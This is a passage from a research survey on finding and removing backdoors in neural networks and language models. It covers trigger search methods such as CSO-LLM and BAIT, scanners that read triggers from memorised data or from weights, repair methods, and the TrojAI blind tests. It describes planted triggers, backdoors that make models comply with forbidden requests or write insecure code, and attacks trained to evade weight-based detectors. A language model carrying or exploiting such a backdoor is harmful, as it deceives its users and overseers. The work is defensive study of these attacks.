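DBS assumes that it is much easier to find a working phrase in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CSO-LLM* how ordinary words can undermine this. They trained a small language model, Flan-T5-small, to classify film reviews, and planted a backdoor that makes it call any review positive if the phrase "Tell me seriously." follows it. The trigger worked on every negative test review. They then scored each of the roughly 30,000 tokens by

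M(z) = average of p(correct class) − p(target class)

over negative reviews with the token z added. M is close to 1 if the token does nothing and close to −1 if it completely changes the verdict.

The best tokens for "positive" were "Effective", "eficient" and "adept", while "Seriously" ranked 830th. Three-token phrases were no better, and 1,891 of them ranked ahead of the planted one. The score also doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. The best phrase scored −0.999 in the backdoored model, and "infectious thoroughly incontournable" scored −0.997 in a clean one.

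A blacklist can keep words that favour the class out of the search, but it is hard to choose a cutoff that spares the trigger. Excluding every word to which the backdoored model assigns a high probability of "positive" would probably exclude the trigger "seriously", which scores at least 0.98 on its own. "Seriously" ranks 521st on this measure, so a list of the top 600 words would also remove it, while a much shorter list would leave hundreds of positive words in the search.

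Li and colleagues (2025) made the blacklist using the model as it was before fine-tuning. This protects the trigger word from being blacklisted if that model is clean, but the length of the list still depends heavily on the threshold. It contained 1,789 tokens at a threshold of 0.85 and 10,148, a third of the vocabulary, at 0.65. The list omitted positive words in other languages, such as the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy). It also omitted "eficiency", which looks like a misspelling of a positive word but is a token that forms part of "deficiency".

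### Taking the class's direction out of the signal

CSO-LLM applies to text an idea that its developers had already used on images, suppressing the ordinary features of the class under test. It adds a penalty to the score:

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

C(z) = average of cos( φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) )

Here x is a text from another class, x′ is a text from the class under test, and φ gives the model's internal features at a chosen layer. The first difference is the direction in which the phrase z moves the features of x, and the second is the direction from those features towards the class under test. Their cosine is 1 if the directions agree and 0 if they are perpendicular. "Magnificent" should move a bad review's features towards those of good reviews. A planted trigger also changes the model's classification, but it doesn't have to move the features in that direction.

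With λ = 50, "Effective" (M = 0.241, C = 0.327) scores 16.6 and "seriously" (M = 0.798, C = 0.100) scores 5.8. Lower scores are better, and "Effective" fell from 1st place to 2,354th while "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd. Some of the printed ranks don't fit the formula ("infectious" ranks ahead of "MUST" despite a higher score), but a few errors would hardly explain a shift this large.

The search found 77 of 80 backdoors in Flan-T5-small models with the new penalty, which compares the phrase's effect with the path from the text to the class. It found 34 with an earlier penalty, which compared the effect with the features of the class itself.

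To build longer triggers, CSO-LLM keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each by one token, trying every choice of token and every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when the score barely improves. Li and colleagues choose the layer and λ without using any models known to be clean or backdoored. They copy the suspect model, plant their own backdoor in half of the copies, and pick the settings that find it.

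The next table adds up their results for Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, on judging sentiment and sorting questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the meaningless "mb". A detection counts only if the method identifies the right class. The last two columns show how many of the planted tokens appeared in the reconstructed triggers.

| Method | Sentiment backdoors found (of 80) | Topic backdoors found (of 80) | Clean models flagged (of 20) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" (of 240) | "mb" (of 80) |
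|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 75 | 76 | 1 | 215 | 77 |
| Same search, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 18 | 27 | 38 |
| DBS | 21 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 71 | 16 | 0 | 10 | – |
| UAT | – | – | – | 12 | 23 |
| GBDA | – | – | – | 0 | 2 |

GBDA also searches over mixtures of tokens. PICCOLO has no entry for "mb" because the word isn't in its dictionary, but it still flagged 39 of the 40 sentiment models with that trigger, so it must have found a different trigger that worked. CSO-LLM is the only method here that usually recovers the planted phrase. It did similarly well on the larger Qwen3-4B, recovering 55 of 60 tokens on the topic task.

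The baselines are probably better than these results suggest. DBS was over 90% accurate in its developers' tests but flagged 19 of 20 clean models in this one, which suggests that its threshold doesn't suit these networks. Li and colleagues also changed some settings, such as limiting PICCOLO to three words instead of seven. In three other combinations of model and task, the recovery figures for the search without the penalty are identical down to the last token, which looks like a copying error.

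CSO-LLM needed 1,400 minutes, or nearly a day, for one Qwen3-0.6B model, compared with 8 minutes for DBS and 60 for PICCOLO. A faster version that adjusts embeddings directly took 20 minutes and found 139 of the 160 backdoors, but it doesn't return any words.

The penalty can also make a detector miss triggers made of words that do favour the class. Li and colleagues tested two such triggers, and CSO-LLM found all ten backdoors with "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The ten it missed were not well hidden, though. Other positive words, such as "outstanding", changed the verdict on 42% of negative reviews in the median case, compared with 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models. ONION, a filter that deletes surprising words from the input, also removed both trigger words, but lowered accuracy by 4%. It doesn't catch "Tell me seriously", which is an unremarkable phrase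 in a review.

### Reconstructing the target instead of the trigger

All these methods treat the language model as a classifier with a short list of possible answers. A chatbot can write anything, so the defender knows neither the trigger nor the output it causes. Searching for both at once works badly. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, a 2026 paper on a related scanner, explains that the error swings back and forth and the search doesn't settle on either.

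The scanner BAIT, from 2025, looks only for the target text. It exploits the way language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Suppose the trigger makes a model answer "Visit our partner site". In training, the model sees this sentence after many different questions, and "our" always follows "Visit". The link between the two words can become so strong that it no longer depends on the trigger. If someone then starts the answer to a harmless question with "Visit", the backdoored model continues with "our partner site".

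BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer. For each one, it takes a set of ordinary prompts x₁ to x_N and computes the average probability of every possible next token v:

average(v) = (1/N) · Σ P(v | x_i, answer so far)

BAIT adds a token with a high average probability across questions to the answer, then repeats the step. In a clean model, the continuation of "Visit" should depend on the question. A recipe might lead to "your local market" and a tax problem to "the tax office", so the averages soon fall. If one sentence keeps a high probability whatever the question, BAIT reports it as the target. This takes one search per token in the vocabulary, instead of one for every possible phrase.

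BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models of eight designs with six types of attack. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the baselines, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026).

BAIT depends on a fixed target text, and many harmful backdoors don't have one. A backdoor can make a model comply with forbidden requests, and the answer then changes with the request. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified a model with such a backdoor as clean, probably for this reason. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code also has no fixed target text, because the flawed code differs from one program to the next. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which react to the length of the input.

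A defender who suspects a particular kind of harm can search for that harm instead of a fixed target text. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) study backdoors that make summaries needlessly long, which is expensive for users who pay by the token. Summaries of legal cases became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long but stayed accurate, so nothing in the text looks wrong. The researchers adapted CSO-LLM by replacing the class probabilities in its score with the change in answer length. This method doesn't need a fixed target text, but the defender still has to think of measuring length.

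### Working triggers that nobody planted

Finding the planted trigger is very hard even if the defender knows the target text exactly. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this, the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023. The organisers gave each participant 100 target texts and a language model with ten triggers planted for each text, and the participants had to find the triggers.

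The organisers scored the submissions in two ways. Recall measures how closely the submitted phrases match the wording of the planted ones. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when given the submitted phrase. Many participants scored close to 1.0 on the second measure, but the best recall was about 0.17. Random sentences had a recall of 0.14, because they share a few words with the triggers. The three baseline methods, UAT, GBDA and another gradient search called PEZ, scored lower, at 0.105 to 0.131.

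So participants found many phrases that produced the target text, but hardly any that the organisers had planted. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports these scores, questions whether such methods are suitable for auditing models and suggests that the gap will widen in larger ones. Finding working phrases helps detect a backdoor only if they are harder to find in a clean model. The challenge didn't test this, because every model in it had backdoors.

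Natural triggers exist in language models, as the clean review classifier shows, and Reese and colleagues cover them in a separate part of the TrojAI report. As with images, a working trigger alone doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

Some of the unplanted phrases may still get their effect from the backdoor, because a language model rarely learns a trigger exactly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a small Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the five tokens often activated it. Fragments were less likely to work on Phi-4-mini.

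*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also produced harmful answers in backdoored models. One of the backdoors that lengthen summaries is triggered by the word "Briefly", but many of its synonyms work too. Low recall matters less if many phrases besides the planted one activate the backdoor.

Conversely, a method can come close to the trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) introduces a method that was tested on a Llama model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst would learn what the trigger is about but would have no example of the misbehaviour.

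That may be the most one can hope for when the trigger is a meaning rather than a string, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers by starting from a known harmful action. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that causes the action, then compared that change with features they could interpret. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

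### Triggers in memorised training data

A defender with access to the poisoned training data has a much easier task. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to read training texts from the suspected target class and describe anything odd. In one example, it found a stray "cf", added it to other reviews, and confirmed the guess from the suspect model's output. But someone who downloads a finished model seldom gets its training data.

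Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the data may be recoverable from the model itself. They prompted 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The models reproduced training examples, and they reproduced the poisoned ones more precisely and in greater variety than the clean ones. The examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger.

The Microsoft scanner first generates 510 such outputs per model, each with different settings for how the model picks its next token. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which leaves a manageable list instead of trillions of phrases.

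It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects:

- The prompt's tokens draw very little on the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, self-attention mostly links the trigger's tokens to one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
- The output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor narrows what the model is likely to write.
- The output differs strongly from what the model writes without the candidate.

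None of these requires the defender to know the target text. The first two are weaker when the backdoor produces insecure code instead of a fixed sentence, because the code still varies with the request.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It outperformed BAIT in the same tests, though with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with backdoors that insert insecure code. It looks for fixed phrases, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context, and it cannot work if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples.

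### Reading the trigger from the weights

Unlike the methods described so far, Khilar's doesn't run the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from, to find which token the changes affect most.

Let ΔW be the change in one of the model's weight matrices and x_k the internal representation of token k when it reaches that matrix, which Khilar measures in the public model. The basic score is

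σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_k‖

over the matrices that receive the token's representation in a given layer. If fine-tuning taught the model to look for a particular token, σ should be large for that token.

This score is useless by itself. Fine-tuning the same public model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task, and the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean models for comparison and computes

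z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among the clean models. Suppose "the" has a score of 9 but usually scores 8.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3 and usually scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. In a test on three backdoors, the raw score recovered none of the triggers and the standardised one recovered all three.

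Khilar takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the token with the largest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 backdoored models, the top token was part of the trigger. No participant in the Trojan Detection Challenge came nearly as close to the planted phrases, but participants had only the model and its target texts, and each of their models had a thousand triggers.

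The same score can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the score still caught every backdoor in that test.

The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar trained eight models to suppress the score as well as respond to the trigger. The backdoors still worked every time, and the method recovered none of the triggers. In each model, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one layer, so a longer list of suspected tokens would have included it, presumably with more false alarms. The method also failed on all 16 models in which the backdoor lay beyond the scanned layers and other changes hid its absence from those layers.

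The method detects a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism that carries out the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts. In another model, the method ranked the trigger first even though further training had already destroyed the backdoor.

All the models had at most half a billion parameters and learned one artificial task, agreeing with a user's wrong answer whenever the trigger appeared. Detection may well be harder in larger models. Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights works much better on small models than on large, complex ones. Khilar cites a detector of this kind whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

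## Removing a backdoor with an inexact trigger

A reconstructed trigger can expose a backdoor without looking much like the planted one. Repair is harder, because a model that has stopped responding to the reconstruction may still respond to the planted trigger. Some users have little choice but to attempt repair, because they have no data to train a new model or their task is so unusual that nobody else offers a suitable one.

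Wang and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to repair models in two ways, retraining and pruning. To retrain a model, they took a tenth of the training images, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one pass over the sample. For example, a stop sign with the reconstructed square on it still has the label "stop", so the model learns to ignore the square. To prune a model, they ranked the neurons in one layer by how much more strongly each activates on images with the reconstructed trigger than on clean images. They then set the neurons' outputs to 0, starting with the highest-ranked, until the reconstructed trigger stopped working.

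### Retraining

The table shows the planted trigger's ASR before and after retraining. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also retrained each model with the planted trigger itself and, separately, with clean images only.

| Model | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Planted trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
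| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining with the reconstructed trigger brought the attack success rate below 7% in all six models. Accuracy fell the most on traffic signs, by 3.6 percentage points. Patching the classes that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

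These results don't show that retraining works with a badly mismatched trigger. The reconstructions were least like the planted triggers in the two Trojan Attack models, but there, retraining on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. In the other four models, retraining on clean images did almost nothing, so the reconstructed trigger must have been what removed the backdoor, but it also resembled the planted one fairly well.

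### Pruning the wrong neurons

On traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the ASR to nearly 0 and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The top 1% of neurons are enough to run the backdoor, but removing only those doesn't stop it, because lower-ranked neurons can run it too. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better, bringing the ASR below 1% in all four models with BadNets backdoors and reducing accuracy by less than 0.8%.

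Pruning failed on the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender, who has only the reconstructed trigger to test with, would have thought the repair had largely succeeded.

To explain the gap, they compared the 1% of neurons that matter most to the planted trigger with the 1% that matter most to the reconstructed one. They divided the number of neurons that appear in both groups by the number that appear in at least one. This ratio was between 0.58 and 0.89 in the BadNets models but only 0.10 and 0.12 in the Trojan Attack models. Since the two groups are the same size, a ratio of 0.89 means that they share about 94% of their neurons, and 0.10 means that they share about 19%. In the Trojan Attack models, pruning therefore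 removed mostly neurons that the planted trigger didn't depend on.

Wang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Trojan Attack strengthening chosen neurons but also affecting others. As a result, many different patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest.

### One target, many triggers

A model can also have several planted triggers for the same target class. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in a traffic-sign model, at the corners, the edges and the centre of the image. Each worked on more than 90% of images. One pass of searching and retraining found and removed only one, but three passes brought the success rate of each square below 5%. Three passes can reconstruct at most three patterns for one class, so learning to ignore one square must have weakened others, perhaps because they differed only in position. Triggers that look different might need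 more passes. When Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for one target in an ImageNet model, TABOR never found the second.

A model backdoored with a single trigger also responds to many others. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted one 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and repeated the trigger search from different random starting points. The reconstructed triggers varied widely, and many worked better than the planted one. Retraining on any one of them may therefore leave the planted trigger working.

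Their remedy is to train a network G that turns random numbers z into a whole range of triggers. It minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · H

where F is the probability that the suspect model gives the target class when an image carries the trigger, and H measures how varied the triggers are. If β is 0.8, a trigger that achieves a probability of 0.9 adds nothing to the first term. G can then improve only by producing more variety.

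Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white triggers, which worked on 92.3% to 99.8% of images before the repair. Retraining on a single reconstructed trigger left an ASR of 2.4% to 51.4%, while retraining on samples from G left 1.2% to 5.9%. But the method requires the trigger's approximate size, and the search applied its triggers the same way the attack did.

### Patterns that still work after the repair

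Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that removing even the exact planted trigger can leave the backdoor in place. A network condenses an image into a much shorter list of features, so many different pixel patterns can have the same effect on those features. They describe the backdoor as a region of feature space that both the planted trigger and other patterns can reach.

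They describe the way into this region by the direction

d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

where the two μ are the average features of images with and without the planted trigger. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets patch, they moved the features of clean images along d. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger itself moves them. They then searched for small changes to each image that produce the target class and also push its features along d.

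Abad, Franch and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-19), three image datasets and four attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet and IAD). They tried three repairs: retraining on the planted trigger with correct labels; BAN's repair method, which retrains the model while disturbing its neurons; and NAD, which retrains it to imitate a clean model's internal activity. In their summary, the new patterns succeeded over 90% of the time after the planted trigger's success rate had fallen to chance. Their detailed figures for BAN and NAD, from ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, are lower.

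| Repair | ASR of the planted trigger | Success rate of the new patterns |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 8–10% | 63–85% |

Models were also retrained on the new patterns themselves. On CIFAR-10, another search then found further patterns that worked on over 95% of images for models backdoored with BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

Much of this success may not come from the backdoor. The search makes a separate change for each image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. An adversarial search that ignored d did about as well, reaching 97% to 99% on ResNet-18 CIFAR-10 models with the same three backdoors. The formal definition of the backdoor region doesn't isolate the backdoor either, because it includes all features that the model assigns to the target class, even those of genuine target-class images. Running the same search on clean models would test whether it needs a backdoor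 to succeed, but Abad, Franch and colleagues report only that the planted triggers don't work on clean models.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compared repaired models with clean ones by adding the same small change to the planted trigger on every image. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, the altered triggers worked on 79% of images in repaired models and 62% in clean ones. The gap was wide on Tiny ImageNet (71% against 40%) but narrower on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (94% against 85%). Repaired models seem to keep some of the backdoor, but much of the altered triggers' success comes from weaknesses that clean models share.

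Zhu and colleagues also looked for leftovers inside the network. They compared how the neurons most involved in the backdoor respond to triggered images in different models, and computed for each layer

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S is a model's similarity to the original backdoored model. If the repaired model has a similarity of 0.9 and a clean model 0.5, the result is 0.8. A value of 0 would mean that the repaired model resembles a clean one, and 1 that nothing has changed. The average over all layers stayed high after several repairs that had cut the ASR almost to zero.

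### How easily the backdoor returns

Retraining a repaired model can also show whether traces of the backdoor remain. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired models for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the planted trigger and the target label. A clean model learns almost nothing about the trigger from so few examples. Models repaired by existing methods quickly relearned the backdoor, including those that BTI-DBF had repaired with its reconstructed triggers. For two of the best methods, the ASR returned to 82% and 85% on average.

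Models retrained on the exact planted trigger behaved like clean ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their average attack success rate rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. This supports the claim in the Isolate Trigger paper that a more precise reconstruction helps removal.

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the model's weights. They mixed the weights of repaired and backdoored models in varying proportions. With most repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the repair that used the exact trigger, the rate stayed low until that share passed 80%.

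Their own repair, PAM, uses BTI-DBF's inexact triggers but pushes the model further away. At each step, it calculates the correction for a model slightly closer to the backdoored one:

minimise ℓ(y, f(x; W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖))

Here W are the current weights, W₀ are the backdoored weights, and ρ is the size of the step back. The slightly more backdoored model makes more errors on triggered images, so the correction is larger and training continues after the ASR is low. In the same ResNet-18 test, PAM lowered the average ASR to 2.2%, and relearning raised it only to 4.6%. Accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose to 7.5% after relearning, compared with 0.9% for the exact trigger.

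A defender can therefore make a fairly durable repair with an inexact trigger. But Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They suggest raising ρ as far as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable.

### Repairing models that link images and text

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has no fixed list of classes to search. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) repairs such models, and its first step is to find the backdoor's target label by adding a universal adversarial pattern to clean images and noting which label becomes more common. In a model whose target was "mushroom", that label's share of the predictions rose by 97 percentage points, while the share of the runner-up, "agaric", rose by 2.

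This seems to conflict with Abad, Franch and colleagues, who found that untargeted adversarial changes rarely led to the target class. The reason may be that they made a new change for each image, while a universal pattern is more likely to exploit a shortcut that many images share. The comparison also requires a list of candidate labels, and all the targets tested were ImageNet classes.

InverTune then reconstructs a mask and pattern that move images towards the target text while keeping the mask small and the images similar to the originals. The reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of images. To locate the backdoor, InverTune picks the layers whose activity the trigger changes unusually strongly, and groups the neurons in them by how they respond. It retrains only the most affected neurons, minimising

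Σ (a_clean − a_triggered)² + β · (s − s₀)²

where a is a neuron's activity with and without the trigger, s is the model's similarity score for an image and a text, and s₀ is that score before the repair. The first term makes the neurons ignore the trigger, and the second preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. Without the second term, accuracy fell to 0.12%.

Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for these models, InverTune cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The best competing method left an ASR of 17.8%. InverTune also left an ASR of at most about 1% in tests with five other attacks and three other network designs, and at most 1.5% with three other targets.

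Sun, Li and colleagues also retrained the neurons with the universal adversarial pattern instead of a reconstructed trigger. The average attack success rate was 53%, compared with less than 1% for the full method. This is good evidence that the reconstructed trigger, though inexact, captures something specific to the backdoor. But Sun, Li and colleagues measured success only with the planted trigger, so it is unclear whether the repaired models would quickly relearn the backdoor.

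### What a test of removal should measure

A low attack success rate (ASR) for the planted trigger means little unless the model is still accurate on clean inputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fewer than half reported this accuracy. They also ran over 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, with a trigger in 0.5% of the training images, the defence AIBD cut the average ASR to 0%, but the models' accuracy was only 3.5%.

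Researchers should also apply the repair to clean models, since a false alarm may lead a user to repair a model that has no backdoor. When Abad, Krček and colleagues applied defences to CIFAR-100 models without a backdoor, the models' average accuracies afterwards ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. Researchers should also repeat their experiments, because the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences across ten repetitions of one experiment.

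A test of backdoor removal should cover both detection and repair, including models in which the detector misses the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to seven kinds of backdoor, it cut the attack success rate below 3% for three of them. For the other four, the rate was unchanged, at between 97% and 99.8%, presumably because the detector had flagged nothing and no repair was made.

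Researchers should try to restore the backdoor, by relearning and with altered triggers, and compare the results with those from a clean model. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) includes a test with altered triggers on traffic signs. In half of the cases, these triggers worked on fewer than 50% of images after the repair. This result would be easier to interpret alongside the same test on clean models.

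## How reliable trigger search is: blind tests and theory

Most of the detection rates above come from researchers who tested their own detectors on models they had trained. In TrojAI's blind tests, NIST ran the teams' finished software on models the teams had never seen. The August 2020 round had 1,104 public, labelled models for developing detectors, 144 hidden models for the test, and another 144 in reserve for checking the results. Later rounds offered fewer public models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

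### The two scores

For each hidden model, a detector returns a probability p that the model has a backdoor. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average over all models of

−log(p) for a backdoored model, or −log(1 − p) for a clean one

A detector that always outputs a probability of 50% has a loss of −log(0.5) = 0.693 on every model, so a score above 0.693 is worse than that constant guess. The target in the early rounds was 0.345, about half that, which a detector would reach by always assigning the correct verdict a probability of 71%.

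The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model is clean, an answer of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and an answer of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9. But AUC depends only on the order of the answers, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

Teams soon learned to improve their cross-entropy without detecting backdoors any better. In round 12, one team restricted its detector to two answers, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. If half the models are clean, both figures fit a detector that flags every backdoored model and one in twelve clean ones. Then 12 of every 13 flagged models, or 92%, would have a backdoor, so 0.92 is the best answer for a flagged model. Another detector from the same team separated backdoored models from clean ones better, with an AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

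TrojAI eventually made AUC its main score. AUC is a sensible way to compare methods, but judging a single model also requires a threshold, which a high AUC doesn't provide.

### What the teams achieved

The table shows some of the trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list. The Purdue University team developed ODSCAN, PICCOLO, DBS and BAIT.

| Round | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
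| Images, August 2020 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Images, August 2020 | SRI International | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Images, August 2020 | Indiana University | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| Images, February 2021 | SRI International | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Images, February 2021 | Indiana University | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | Indiana University | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Purdue | 0.96 | 0.17 |
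| Network traffic, February 2024 | SRI International | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Indiana's first entry ranked models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its average cross-entropy was 6.19, nine times that of a constant guess. The detector must have made some very confident errors. If each error had been a backdoor probability of 0.999 for a clean model or 0.001 for a backdoored one, about nine in ten verdicts would have had to be wrong to produce that average. Given the AUC, it is more likely that there were fewer errors, with probabilities even closer to 0 or 1. The network-traffic detector had the same AUC, but its probabilities were less extreme, so its cross-entropy was slightly lower than that of a constant guess.

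The perfect AUC for language models comes from only 12 hidden models. The detector ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, but its cross-entropy of 0.32 shows that the probabilities it assigned were not very close to 0 or 1.

The full table covers 17 of the programme's 24 detection rounds. Reese and colleagues present it as evidence that trigger inversion worked in more than half of the rounds, so the table probably leaves out rounds where the method did badly or no team relied on it.

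The testers combined detectors by training a classifier on the outputs of each team's best detector, and checked the classifier by cross-validation. It beat the best single detector in ten of the first eleven rounds. In round 4, for example, its cross-entropy was 0.228, compared with 0.322 for the best single detector. However, Reese and colleagues report that the benefit of combining detectors varied on the reserve models.

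### Detectors fitted to one round

The testers ran detectors from image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds to see how specialised the detectors were. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. SRI's round 4 detectors did well on round 4 but not on the earlier rounds. The team that included Purdue produced the most general detectors, and some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3.

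The comparison is hard to interpret because it used cross-entropy. A detector whose probabilities are all too high on another round's models scores badly even if it still ranks those models correctly. But a user who relied on the detector's usual threshold would get wrong verdicts.

In round 4, detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones. Three early entries from Purdue's team did very well on public models and poorly on hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the public models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the target.

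Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours, so they might also have tuned their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error. The reserve models were a check on this. In the cases Reese and colleagues present, detectors did about as well on the reserve models as on the hidden ones, which suggests that such tuning did not inflate the published scores.

### Sensitivity to settings

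The testers also retrained two leading detectors from the object-detection round of August 2022. They changed one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the range the detector's developers recommended, and judged 119 models at each value. This gave 15,232 verdicts per setting.

With its best settings, one of these detectors had an AUC of 0.99. Varying the number of features its decision trees could use made 21% of its verdicts wrong, varying its learning rate made 10% wrong, and varying the minimum number of examples in each branch made only 1% wrong. For the other detector, varying the learning rate made 9% wrong. These figures show that a detector can be very accurate with one choice of settings and much less accurate with another that looks equally reasonable. They don't directly measure how sensitive a trigger search is, because both detectors use decision trees trained on labelled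 models.

Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well across different network designs and source datasets, but were extremely sensitive to how the models had been trained, how accurate the models were, and what their triggers looked like. These influences are hard to separate. In round 4, the testers had only about 300 models, while the settings they studied could be combined in about 900 million ways.

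### Backdoors that work only sometimes

TrojAI normally rejected backdoored models whose triggers were unreliable. But an attacker with many chances to use a trigger may not need it to be reliable, so the testers ran existing detectors on some of the rejected models.

In a question-answering round, TrojAI accepted a backdoored model only if its backdoor scored at least 0.75 on a measure of how closely the answers matched the attacker's target. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors found the rejected models almost as easily as the accepted ones, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

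Results for large language models were much less consistent. Four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC on the April 2024 models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their AUCs varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. The sample is small, but it shows that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones.

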